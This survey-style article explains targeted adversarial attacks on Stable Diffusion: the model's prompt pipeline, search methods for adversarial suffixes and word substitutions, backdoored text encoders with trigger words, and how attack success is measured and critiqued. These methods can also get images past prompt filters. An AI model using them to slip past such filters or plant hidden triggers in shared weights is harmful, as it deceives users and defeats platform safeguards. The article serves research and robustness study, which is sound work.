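# Targeted adversarial attacks on Stable Diffusion and what they reveal about text-conditioned image generation

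## How Stable Diffusion turns a prompt into an image, and what a targeted attack is

Stable Diffusion is a family of models that generate images to match a text description, called a prompt. CompVis, a computer-vision group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, and the company Stability AI released the first public version in August 2022. Anyone could download its weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, report that it had more than ten million users within two months. They also note that most research on attacking image generators uses Stable Diffusion, because it is open and many platforms run it.

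An adversarial attack is a deliberate, often small change that makes a model's output wrong. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses beforehand what the wrong output will be. For example, an attacker might add a few odd words to the end of a prompt about a dog in a park so that the model generates a picture of a rooster. The attacker can change the prompt, a picture that the user uploads for editing, or the model's weights.

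### From prompt to picture

CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, which also documents version 1.4, uses the example prompt "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars". A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 49,000 entries. Each of these ten words is common enough to have its own token, but the tokenizer splits a rare word or a random string into several. It then adds a start marker and an end marker and pads the sequence to 77 tokens, the most the text encoder accepts. A lookup table replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers.

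The text encoder, which in the 1.x versions is OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, then mixes the 77 embeddings, so that the list of numbers at "horse" also carries some information about the preceding words "astronaut riding". It outputs 77 lists of 768 numbers each. These lists are the only information about the prompt that later components receive.

Stable Diffusion starts from noise and works on a compressed form of the image. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, observed that most of the information in a digital image is detail that nobody notices, and that earlier models used most of their computing power on it. They therefore first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder $\mathcal{E}$ shrinks an image $x$ to a small latent representation $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$ and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ expands it so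 that $\mathcal{D}(z)$ looks nearly like $x$. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the latent is eight times smaller in each direction and has four channels. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels (786,432 numbers) becomes a latent of 64 by 64 by 4 (16,384 numbers), which is 48 times fewer. When the user supplies only a prompt, the encoder isn't used and the decoder runs at the end. The encoder runs when the user supplies a picture to edit, which makes attacks through the input image possible.

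Between the noise and the decoder stands the denoiser. Its training is simple to describe. Take the latent $z_0$ of a training image and blend it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{a_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\, \epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the step, and $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so a late $z_t$ is almost pure noise. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ gets $z_t$, the step $t$ and the caption's embeddings $c$, and has to predict the noise. Training minimises the squared error, averaged over images, captions, noise and steps:

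$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise $z_T$, predicts the noise in it, removes some of it, and repeats until it reaches a clean latent $z_0$, which the decoder turns into the picture. CompVis used 50 of these steps when it evaluated its models.

The words enter the denoiser through cross-attention. In the early versions the denoiser is a UNet, a network that shrinks the latent in stages and expands it again, and cross-attention layers sit at many of these stages. Each one computes

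$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the forming image, one for each region. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt's embeddings, one of each for every token, and $d$ is the length of a query or key. For each region, the layer compares the query with all the keys, and the softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The layer then mixes the tokens' values in those shares and adds the mixture back into the image. Ideally, the region where the horse is forming draws heavily on "horse". Because the shares add up to one, any share an added token takes in a region leaves less for the other tokens there.

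### Guidance and seeds

Left to this procedure alone, the model tends to follow the prompt only loosely. Stable Diffusion therefore uses classifier-free guidance. At every step the denoiser runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the system exaggerates the difference. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues' survey:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t, c, t) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) + \alpha\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t)\big)$$

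The left side is the noise estimate the system uses. Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ is the prompt's embeddings, $\varnothing$ is the embedding of the empty prompt, and $\alpha$ is the guidance scale. When $\alpha = 1$, the empty-prompt term cancels out and the ordinary prediction remains. CompVis' example code sets $\alpha$ to 7.5. The denoiser works with an empty prompt because CompVis dropped the caption from 10% of the examples in the last stage of training.

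Guidance strengthens whatever the embeddings encode, whether or not the user meant it, so it also amplifies the effect of an attack. If an altered prompt shifts the denoiser's prediction at some step by $\delta$, the guided estimate shifts by $\alpha\delta$, or seven and a half times as much, because the empty-prompt term in the formula does not depend on the prompt.

Which astronaut appears and where the horse stands depend on the starting noise $z_T$, a random draw of 16,384 numbers determined by the random seed. The same prompt with another seed gives a different picture, because the denoiser starts from different noise and each step works on the result of the one before. A prompt therefore defines a probability distribution over images, and the seed selects one sample from it. With the seed and all other settings fixed, the model produces the same picture again, apart from small numerical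 differences between machines. Hosted services offer this as a feature. For example, Cloudflare's documentation page *stable-diffusion-xl-base-1.0* lists a seed setting "for reproducibility" and a default guidance scale of 7.5.

### What CLIP learned, and what it had no need to learn

CLIP was not made for drawing pictures. OpenAI published it in 2021 as a way to match images with text. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on about 400 million images and their captions from the internet. Training proceeds in batches. For a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions, the image encoder turns each image into a single embedding and the text encoder does the same with each caption. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, which is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The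 loss for image $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a positive number that sets how sharply the loss separates close scores. A matching term compares each caption with all the images. Training lowers both, which pulls every image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other $N-1$.

In most batches, the nouns are enough to match each caption to its image. Few batches contain both a caption about an astronaut riding a horse and one about a horse riding an astronaut, so the training signal for word order is weak. Strings that appear in no caption get no direct training signal, so training doesn't directly constrain their embeddings. An attacker who can search through such strings may find some whose embeddings are close to that of "rooster".

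OpenAI trained the text encoder with a matching loss on one embedding for the whole caption, but Stable Diffusion's denoiser receives the separate outputs at all 77 token positions (the "non-pooled output" in CompVis' model card). The single embedding and these outputs are closely related because the same layers produce both. Still, an attack that optimizes the single embedding affects the denoiser's input only indirectly, so it can score well on that embedding and fail to produce the target image.

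Rombach and colleagues originally trained their text encoder jointly with the denoiser, so errors in the image could correct how the encoder represented the text. Stable Diffusion instead uses CLIP's text encoder with its weights frozen. The denoiser could still learn to compensate for CLIP's quirks on ordinary captions, but not on strings outside its training captions. Errors in the embeddings of those strings go uncorrected, because no later stage compares the image with the prompt. The system computes the embeddings once, feeds them to every cross-attention layer at each of the about 50 steps, and multiplies their effect by the guidance scale each time.

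### Versions

This description fits the versions that most attack papers tested, 1.4 to 2.1. Later ones differ in the parts that matter here.

| Version | Released | Text encoders | Denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | August 2022 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | UNet with cross-attention |
| 2.1 | December 2022 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | UNet with cross-attention |
| SDXL 1.0 | July 2023 | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | larger UNet with cross-attention |
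| 3 Medium | June 2024 | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG and T5-XXL | multimodal diffusion transformer |
| 3.5 | October 2024 | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG and T5-XXL | multimodal diffusion transformer |

Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses the ViT-H text encoder from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP trained on public data, according to Stability AI's entry for the model in Microsoft's model catalogue. A different text encoder, trained by the same method, therefore processes an attack suffix that works on version 1.4 when it is used on 2.1. For the newest models, Stability AI's readme, *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large*, lists the three frozen text encoders, and its reference code, *Stable Diffusion 3.5* (2024), also covers version 3.

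Two changes in version 3 limit how far the older results apply to it. The first is the use of T5-XXL, a Google language model trained only on text, which may not share CLIP's weaknesses. A suffix that misleads the CLIP encoders may leave T5-XXL's output mostly intact. The second is that the new denoiser has no separate cross-attention layers. It processes text and image in a single attention operation, so the text representation changes as the image forms. Experiments are needed to determine whether this makes the model harder to attack.

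Stable Diffusion 3.5 is the newest text-to-image model in its line shown on Stability AI's pages. Its largest variant has 8.1 billion parameters (Waters, 2024, *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion 3.5 Text-to-Image Generation Model*). A listing of the company's news from October 2025 still mentions version 3.5. The company has since moved towards commercial products, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Brand Studio for brand-consistent image generation*. This may be why no successor has followed on the old schedule.

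### Targeted and untargeted attacks

The clean prompt is the prompt before any tampering, and the adversarial prompt is the altered version. An untargeted attack succeeds if the image departs from the clean prompt in any way, such as showing a cat or a sofa when the clean prompt describes a dog. A targeted attack succeeds only if it produces the result the attacker chose, which can be adding a certain object, removing one, or changing the style. This is much harder, because an attacker who wants a rooster fails if the image shows a cat.

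Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, give a formal definition for the case where something has to appear. Let $DM$ be the diffusion model, $x$ a clean prompt, $p_t$ a target category with no relation to $x$, and $C$ an image classifier. The attacker looks for an adversarial prompt $\tilde{x}$ such that

$$C(DM(\tilde{x})) = p_t, \qquad Q(\tilde{x}, p_t) = 0, \qquad Sim(x, \tilde{x}) \geq \xi$$

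The first condition is that the classifier labels the image as the target. The second is that the prompt contains no word related to the target, and $Q$ is a detector that returns 1 if it does. The third keeps the new prompt similar to the old one, with $\xi$ as the threshold. Without the second condition the attack would be trivial, since anybody can get a rooster by typing "rooster". For attacks on style, a second classifier must also still find the original object, so that a photograph of a dog turns into a cartoon of a dog and not of something else.

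Zhang and colleagues use "targeted" more narrowly in their survey, only for attacks that get forbidden content past a model's safeguards, and they class every other attack they review as untargeted. The rooster example would not fit neatly into either group. The broader sense, in which an attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the result, is more useful for finding out which component failed because it allows experiments with harmless objects.

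Someone who can type any prompt has little need to trick the model into drawing a rooster, so many targeted attacks are better read as diagnostic tests than as threats. They become a practical threat when something, such as a prompt filter, keeps the attacker from requesting the image directly, or when one person writes the prompt and another runs it.

### What the attacker can reach

How much an attack proves depends on what the attacker had to know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and all its weights, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the result. But computing gradients from the finished image back to the prompt takes a lot of computation, because they have to pass through every denoising step.

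An attacker with access to only the text encoder can test thousands of candidate prompts without generating any images. Zhang, Wang and Liu work in this setting, which they call grey-box, and treat the denoiser and the image decoder as closed. The assumption is realistic because developers tend to take a published encoder and freeze it, so an attacker may have the encoder even when the denoiser is secret. Stability AI points out that all three encoders in version 3.5 are public. Finding a prompt is still difficult because gradients suggest continuous changes while a prompt consists of discrete tokens, and much of the ingenuity in the attack papers goes into that search.

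In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit prompts to a service and look at what it returns, as an ordinary customer would. Without access to gradients, the attacker has to search by trial and error, and each trial takes time and may cost money.

An attacker who controls the weights can modify a model, usually its text encoder, so that a trigger character or word changes the image whenever it appears in a prompt. The attacker then shares the model for others to download. The victim is the user who types a prompt containing the trigger, whereas in the other three cases the user is normally the attacker.

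### Counting successes

An adversarial prompt, like any prompt, produces a different image for each seed, so a single image is weak evidence that an attack works. The important quantity is the probability $p$ that a random seed yields the attacker's result, which can be estimated only by generating many images. With $n$ seeds, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Six successes in ten tries suggest a rate of 60%, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Reducing that error to about 5 points takes a hundred tries.

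Measuring an attack's effect also requires subtracting ordinary failures, because Stable Diffusion leaves things out and mixes things up even without an attack. According to CompVis' model card, version 1 does poorly on prompts such as "A red cube on top of a blue sphere". If the clean prompt about the astronaut already loses its horse in 10% of pictures, an attack has had very little effect if the horse is missing from 15%. A fair test runs the clean prompt over the same number of seeds as the attacked prompt. It also uses fresh seeds for the final count, because if an attacker tries fifty suffixes and reports the best one on the seeds used to select it, the result will partly reflect luck.

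The main figure in most papers is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal, but papers differ in what they count as one attack. Some count each picture separately, while others count each prompt and call it a success if enough of its pictures, or even just one, show the target. These definitions can give very different rates. A prompt that works on 30% of seeds has a 30% success rate per picture, but it has a 97% chance of producing at least one success in ten pictures, since $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$. Success rates from different papers therefore cannot be compared without checking how each paper defines them.

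Researchers can use an image classifier to check whether an attack worked. A classifier is fast and applies the same standard every time, but it can only assign labels from a fixed list. A picture that contains both a dog and a rooster, or a blend of the two, still gets one top label, and that label determines whether the attack counts as a success. The CLIP score doesn't need a fixed list, because it is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of the picture and its embedding of any chosen text. Scoring the picture against the clean prompt measures how far it has drifted from that prompt, while scoring it against "a photo of a rooster" measures how well it matches the target. Many papers multiply the score by 100.

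The weakness of the CLIP score is that it relies on the same kind of model as the system under attack. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a CLIP model to encode the prompt, and many attacks search for prompts by CLIP similarity. If a CLIP model is also used to score the result, the same blind spots may affect the encoding, the search and the evaluation. Scoring the image against the adversarial prompt would be the worst choice, because the text embedding would contain the error that the attack exploits. Zhang, Wang and Liu's definition is better in this respect because it measures success with a separate classifier, although their search uses CLIP.

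Untargeted attacks can be evaluated without labels. The survey describes a method by Gao and colleagues that compares a set of pictures from the clean prompt with a set from the adversarial one. It adds together the average similarity within each set, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. A large result means that the sets differ by more than seeds alone would explain, but it doesn't indicate what the new pictures show. People are still the best judges of that, but they are slow and expensive and disagree about borderline cases, so they are most useful for checking a sample of the automated results.

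## Removing an object with five added characters

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu reported in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (2023) that adding five characters to a prompt can change much of what Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws. An attacker can also choose the characters so that one named object disappears from the picture. They called the attack "query-free" because the search for these characters uses only the text encoder and never queries the complete image generator. The researchers generated images only afterwards, to check what the altered prompts produce.

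This reduces the compute the search needs. At the usual 50 steps, generating one picture takes 100 passes through the denoiser, while scoring a candidate string takes one pass through the much smaller text encoder. But the attacker is optimizing the change in the embedding, which doesn't guarantee that the picture will change.

### Pushing a prompt away from its own meaning

In the untargeted version, the attacker wants the altered prompt's embedding to be as unlike the clean prompt's as possible. Write $\tau$ for the text encoder, $x$ for the clean prompt and $x'$ for the adversarial prompt, which is $x$ with five characters added. The attacker solves

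$$\min_{x'} \cos\big(\tau(x), \tau(x')\big)$$

The formula doesn't specify what the picture should show instead.

These changes are called character-level perturbations because the attacker works with letters, digits and symbols rather than whole words. CLIP's training did little to constrain the embeddings of jumbled strings such as "x%7q&".

If the attacker can choose from 100 characters, there are $100^5$, or ten billion, possible strings of five. That is too many to try even with a cheap test, so Zhuang and colleagues compared three ways of searching:

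- Greedy search fills one position at a time and keeps whichever character lowers the cosine most. It needs only about 500 tests in this example, but it never reconsiders an early choice, and a character that does little by itself may matter a lot in combination.
- Genetic search keeps a whole population of strings, scores them all, and builds the next generation by altering and recombining the best ones.
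- Gradient search, in a form called projected gradient descent (PGD), treats the added text as continuous numbers, follows the slope of the cosine, and then converts the result back to real text. Some of the gain can get lost in that conversion. It also needs the encoder's weights, whereas the other two need only its outputs.

*CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compares the three on a larger scale, as baselines for its own attack. On 1,000 short prompts, genetic search lowered the CLIP score from 0.279 to 0.257, PGD lowered it to 0.263, and greedy search lowered it only to 0.276.

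### A vote on which numbers encode the object

To erase one object and keep the rest, the attacker first has to find out which parts of the embedding depend on that object. Suppose the object is a bicycle. The attacker writes pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the bicycle is there, such as "a beach at sunset with a bicycle" and "a beach at sunset". Call the sentences of pair $i$ $s_i$ and $s_i'$, and subtract their embeddings:

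$$d_i = \tau(s_i) - \tau(s_i')$$

The result has one number for each dimension of the embedding. A positive number means that mentioning the bicycle raised that dimension, and a negative one means that it lowered it. A single pair isn't reliable, since the numbers also depend on how "bicycle" interacts with "beach" and "sunset". So the pairs vote. For each dimension $j$, the attacker looks only at the sign of the change in each of the $n$ pairs and adds the signs up:

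$$I_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \left|\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{sign}(d_{i,j})\right| > \epsilon n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Zhuang and colleagues call the dimensions that pass "steerable key dimensions". They used ten sentences and a threshold $\epsilon$ of 0.9, so the sum has to exceed 9 in absolute value. A dimension therefore passes only if the bicycle moves it the same way in all ten pairs, which gives a sum of 10 or −10. Agreement in nine of the ten pairs, or 90%, isn't enough, because the sum is then only 8 or −8.

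How many dimensions would pass by luck? If the object had no consistent effect on a dimension, each sign would be a coin toss, and ten tosses all come out the same with probability

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{512} \approx 0.2\%$$

So about one irrelevant dimension in 512 would pass by chance. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a list of 768 numbers at each token position, so that amounts to one or two per list. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would also admit nine-to-one votes and raise the share passing by chance to about 2.1%, eleven times the share at the current threshold.

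An irrelevant dimension can also pass for a reason other than luck. In every pair, the sentence with the bicycle is also the longer one, so a dimension that responds to length, or to the presence of any second object, would receive a unanimous vote even if it had nothing to do with bicycles. Comparing "with a bicycle" to "with an umbrella" would remove much of this problem.

The votes form a mask $I$ of ones and zeros. Multiplying an embedding by the mask, dimension by dimension (written $\odot$), sets everything except the key dimensions to zero, and the attacker then runs the same search as before on what remains:

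$$\min_{x'} \cos\big(\tau(x) \odot I,\ \tau(x') \odot I\big)$$

The mask marks which dimensions the bicycle affects but not in which direction, so the search moves the prompt away from its old values on those dimensions, but not specifically towards "no bicycle". The objective also has no term that keeps the other dimensions from changing. The rest of the picture stays the same only if the five characters happen to change those dimensions very little, or if the changes don't affect the denoiser's output.

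"Targeted" means that the attacker chooses which object to erase, but not what, if anything, replaces it. This makes the task much easier than turning a dog into a rooster. If the target is a bicycle, any picture without one counts as a success.

### How strong the evidence is

Zhuang and colleagues tested 20 prompts and generated ten images for each. The untargeted attack reduced the average CLIP score from 0.277 for clean prompts to 0.203. In the targeted experiments, the score fell from 0.229 to 0.186.

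Five random characters lowered the untargeted score by only 0.006, to 0.271, while the chosen characters lowered it by 0.074, about twelve times as much. This rules out the explanation that any clutter at the end of a prompt ruins the picture. Accidental typos should therefore do little harm to ordinary users' images. Similarly, *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found that the scores of a range of text-to-image models dropped only slightly when prompts contained natural variations. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) points out that injected symbols and digits are not typical of what people type into a search box, and it studied ordinary misspellings, changes of case and paraphrases instead.

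The control with "WALL-E", a familiar name rather than a meaningless string, bears on another explanation. A familiar name can add its own subject to the picture, which may crowd out the original one. If the five characters worked this way, the attack would amount to a disguised request for something else. One name isn't enough to settle this, which would require trying many real words of about the same length on the same seeds.

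Results on real words suggest that this control matters a lot. Du, Li and colleagues attacked the same family of models with readable text in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (2023). They kept the name of the object and changed or added other words, so that "a photo of a stingray" became "a photo of a stingray and a vulture". An attack succeeded if a CLIP classifier no longer recognised the original object. Their optimized wording succeeded for 91.1% of 1,000 short prompts, but random changes of wording succeeded for 79.2%. On long prompts the gap was much wider, 81.2% against 41.4%. Their results table omits the failure rate for clean prompts, so some of these successes may be failures that would have happened without an attack. Short prompts are evidently so fragile that success on them is weak evidence for an attack unless it beats a random change of the same kind. Zhuang and colleagues'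 attack beats random characters, but these are a weaker baseline than random nouns.

The sample is also small. Each condition has 200 images, ten for each of 20 prompts, but the ten images for a prompt share the same five characters and tend to succeed or fail together. For a yes-or-no outcome with a true rate of 50%, the standard error would be 3.5 percentage points with 200 independent images and 11 with 20. The real uncertainty lies somewhere between. Xia and colleagues measured a much smaller drop for the same genetic search, 0.022 on 1,000 prompts. That may be because they used different prompts, but it is still a reason not to treat 0.074 as typical.

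The CLIP score used to judge the attack falls when the bicycle vanishes, but it also falls when the bicycle becomes a sketch or the whole scene turns into texture. Zhuang and colleagues say that their targeted attack removes the chosen content "without causing much change in untargeted image content". Supporting that claim takes two measurements, one that falls for the bicycle and one that stays level for the beach. CLIP scores could in principle provide both, but the encoder under attack also comes from CLIP, and the paper doesn't name the CLIP model used for scoring. A person could have checked all 200 pictures for the object in an hour.

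### Tree search over characters

Xia and colleagues' CAHS-Attack, published in November 2025, keeps the untargeted objective but uses a more intensive search. Both of its stages use only the cosine similarity between text embeddings. Xia and colleagues call the method black-box because it needs no gradients, but the attacker still needs the text encoder, so it is a grey-box attack in Zhang, Wang and Liu's terms.

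The first stage is a genetic search that replaces three characters in the prompt. Each mutation either tries a new character at one of the three altered positions, or restores the original character at one of them and alters a different position. The number of changed characters stays at three. Xia and colleagues dropped the usual step of recombining two parents because it produces incoherent text.

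The best of these prompts become starting points for Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a three-character suffix one character at a time. The algorithm follows the branch with the lowest average cosine so far, adds a character, fills the remaining positions at random several times, and scores the results. It then updates the averages along the branch. A branch with a poor average can still contain a very effective suffix, so the algorithm also stores the best complete suffix it has seen. The final prompt is the one with the lowest cosine from either stage.

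Xia and colleagues tested the attack only on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used 1,000 short prompts of the form "A photo of [class]" and 1,000 long descriptions written by GPT-4, all taken from Du and colleagues. They generated 50 images per class, or 50,000 for each evaluation. In the table, text similarity is the cosine similarity between the clean and altered prompts, and lower values in every column mean a stronger attack.

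| Attack | Text similarity, short | CLIP score, short | Text similarity, long | CLIP score, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.279 | 1.000 | 0.318 |
| Query-free, greedy | 0.721 | 0.276 | 0.818 | 0.313 |
| Query-free, genetic | 0.600 | 0.257 | 0.797 | 0.318 |
| PGD | 0.653 | 0.263 | 0.806 | 0.325 |
| Word changes (Du and colleagues) | 0.522 | 0.269 | 0.781 | 0.331 |
| CAHS, suffix only | 0.622 | 0.259 | 0.799 | 0.323 |
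| CAHS, replaced characters only | 0.234 | 0.163 | 0.388 | 0.256 |
| CAHS, replaced characters and a fixed suffix | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.367 | 0.257 |
| CAHS, complete | 0.185 | 0.149 | 0.328 | 0.253 |

The complete attack greatly outperforms the older ones, but the tree search contributes little to the improvement. On short prompts, replacing three characters accounts for 0.116 of the total 0.130 drop in CLIP score. A fixed suffix such as "###" does nearly as well as one found by the search. The suffix alone, which leaves every word of the prompt intact, lowers the score by only 0.020 on short prompts and raises it slightly on long ones.

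The likely reason is that the genetic stage can damage the object's name. The paper's opening example changes "bicycle" to "bic)cle". In "A photo of ant", three replacements can erase the word "ant", and a human illustrator wouldn't know what to draw either. Zhuang and colleagues left the name intact and added characters after it, which makes a missing object much more surprising. The two attacks have the same formula, but much of CAHS-Attack's advantage may come from prompts that no longer name the object.

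Another problem with the comparison on long prompts is the Fréchet inception distance (FID) that Xia and colleagues report. FID measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, and it should rise when an attack damages the images. All four older attacks have a lower FID (15.8 to 16.6) than the clean prompts (17.95), which, taken literally, means the attacks made the images more realistic. The clean values match those that Du and colleagues published two years earlier to the second decimal, which suggests that Xia and colleagues copied them instead of measuring them under their own settings. Du and colleagues reported an FID of 29.65 for their own attack on long prompts, but Xia and colleagues report 16.34 for the same attack, so it's hard to say how strong the baselines were in that test.

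### Is the text encoder at fault?

Both papers conclude that the weakness lies in the text encoder. Zhuang and colleagues write that the vulnerability "is rooted in the lack of robustness of text encoders", and Xia and colleagues attribute it to "the inherent vulnerability" of CLIP's text encoder. This is partly true by construction, because the prompt affects the image only through the encoder's output. An ordinary request for a different picture also changes the image by changing that output. Showing that the encoder is at fault therefore requires evidence that its output changed more than the prompt's meaning did.

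Chosen characters change the picture, while random ones leave it nearly as it was, even though both strings are equally meaningless to a human reader. This is evidence that the text encoder isn't very robust, since a more robust one would treat them alike. CAHS-Attack is weaker evidence than it seems, because its strongest results involve damaged words. Its experiments also use only one encoder and one denoiser, so they can't show how much each contributes to the failure. The paper calls the attack "transferable" but reports no test on a second model.

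Xia and colleagues' results show that the size of the shift in the text embedding doesn't fully determine an attack's effect on the image. On short prompts, Du and colleagues' word changes moved the embedding further than the genetic query-free search did (a text similarity of 0.522 against 0.600) but lowered the CLIP score less. On long prompts, the four older attacks lowered the text similarity to about 0.8 with hardly any effect on the CLIP score. A large shift in the embedding can evidently be harmless, depending on what the denoiser does with it.

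CLIP's architecture gives another reason to look beyond the encoder. In its text encoder, the output at each position depends only on that position and the ones before it. If the attacker adds a space and five characters after "bicycle", the embedding at "bicycle" stays the same, and only the outputs at the new tokens, the end marker and the padding can change. The denoiser still receives the original embedding, so when the bicycle disappears, the denoiser has given the changed outputs more influence than this embedding. The encoder produces the misleading outputs, but the object is lost only when the denoiser combines them with the rest.

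Du and colleagues ran an experiment that prevented the encoder from mixing the words for different objects. They had found that a long description of a mountain produces a bird when the word "peak" is changed to "peafowl". They then encoded "A photo of a mountain" and "A photo of a peafowl" separately, so that neither could affect the other's embedding, and gave the denoiser both embeddings joined end to end. Almost nothing of the mountain appeared. Their explanation is that some objects take shape in fewer denoising steps than others, and the faster one determines the outline before the slower one has formed. The experiment used only one pair of ordinary nouns, and meaningless characters may work differently, but it shows that an object can vanish even when the encoder represented it correctly.

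*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tests the encoder claim directly by replacing the encoder in SDXL and leaving the denoiser alone. With encoders trained to withstand altered characters, SDXL's pictures matched the original captions better under attack. This is the best support for the claim, but the denoiser could also be at fault, so Gao and colleagues compared the two components.

Neither Zhuang and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues tested a model that combines CLIP with T5. Stable Diffusion 3 is one such model, and *oboro* (2025) names FLUX.1, a rival image generator, as another.

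## Steering a prompt to a chosen object or style

To make an unrelated object appear, the search must move the prompt toward that object as well as away from its original meaning. Zhang, Wang and Liu used a targeted search of this kind to attack Stable Diffusion 2.1. In one example, the clean prompt is "A dome crowns the elegant architecture of the museum" and the target is pizza. The search added "toppings pepperoni" to the prompt, and the model generated an image of a pizza.

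Besides producing the target, a successful prompt has to avoid words related to it and stay similar to the clean prompt. The paper gives no value for the similarity threshold. In practice, similarity comes from limiting the attacker to one of two edits:

- Suffix addition leaves the clean prompt alone and adds up to five tokens at the end.
- Word substitution keeps the nouns and replaces the verbs, prepositions, adjectives and adverbs. An automatic tagger decides which word is which.

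### A target made of pictures

The most direct method would be to generate a picture, measure how far the classifier is from answering "pizza", and trace that error back to the prompt. This grey-box attacker can't do it, because the path runs through the closed denoiser. Zhang, Wang and Liu rely on CLIP instead, which places pictures and matching captions close together. They have Stable Diffusion generate ten reference pictures from the prompt "a photo of pizza", and CLIP's image encoder turns each of them into an embedding $r_u$. The search then looks for a prompt whose embedding $f$ is close to all ten:

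$$L_{match} = \frac{1}{U}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\left(1 - \frac{r_u \cdot f}{\lVert r_u\rVert\,\lVert f\rVert}\right), \qquad U = 10$$

Write $\hat r_u$ and $\hat f$ for the same vectors scaled to length one. The loss becomes

$$L_{match} = 1 - \hat f \cdot \left(\frac{1}{U}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\hat r_u\right)$$

So the ten pictures act as a single target direction, their average. Averaging preserves what the pictures share, which should be the pizza, and partly cancels out the plates and tables that differ between them.

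A low loss makes a pizza more likely to appear in the image but doesn't guarantee it, because $f$ is CLIP's single embedding for the whole prompt, which the denoiser doesn't take as input.

### Why words can't follow a gradient

Each token enters the text encoder as one row of a lookup table, and in version 2.1 each row is a list of 1,024 numbers. The gradient of the loss shows how to change those numbers to bring the prompt closer to pizza. But the table has only about 49,000 rows, and a slightly changed row almost never matches another row, so the new vector has no corresponding token that someone could type.

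*A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025) divides the remedies into two groups. Some methods approximate gradients over discrete tokens. Others optimize continuous vectors without converting them to tokens, so they don't help someone who has to submit text.

An attacker could optimize the vectors freely and swap each for its nearest token at the end, but the nearest token may be a long way off, and then most of the effect is gone. Swapping after every step has a different problem. If the steps are small, the nearest token is always the one the search just left, and it never moves. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, discuss both problems and get around them with a method called PEZ, which keeps two versions of the prompt. Zhang, Wang and Liu use the same scheme a year later, without citing PEZ, and call the typable version the "proxy embedding". Each round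 has three steps:

1. For every position $k$ that the attacker may change, find the permitted token whose embedding is nearest to the continuous vector $\tilde e^k$. These tokens make up the proxy, $E_p$.
2. Run the proxy through the text encoder and compute the loss and its gradient there.
3. Apply that gradient to the continuous vectors and leave the proxy to the next round:

$$\tilde E \leftarrow \tilde E - \eta\,\nabla_{E_p} L_{match}$$

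where $\eta$ is the step size.

Suppose, in one dimension, that the permitted tokens sit at 0, 1 and 2. The search starts at 0, where the gradient gives a step of 0.2 to the right. If the search snaps to the nearest token after each step, it keeps returning to 0. If it instead updates a separate continuous copy, the copy moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6. The nearest token is now 1, so the next gradient is computed there. Small steps can add up to a change of word, while the search measures the loss only at prompts that someone could type.

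Because the gradient is computed at one point and applied to another, a step can make the prompt worse. Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, ran PEZ with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found that it swings widely between good and poor prompts, so they kept the best one it had visited. The algorithm that Zhang, Wang and Liu published returns the prompt from the last step. If their code does the same, some of their failed prompts may have been better a few steps earlier. Keeping the best prompt would take almost no extra computation, because the search already computes the loss at every step.

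Restricting the search to real tokens can also bring the generated images closer to the target. Wen and colleagues optimized eight unrestricted continuous vectors and fed them to Stable Diffusion 2, which shares its text encoder with the CLIP model they used. On pictures from the LAION dataset, the resulting images had a similarity of 0.408 to the target picture, compared with 0.697 for eight real tokens. The unrestricted vectors probably score well under CLIP but lie in regions that the denoiser was not trained on. Using real tokens keeps the search close to inputs that the denoiser can turn into images.

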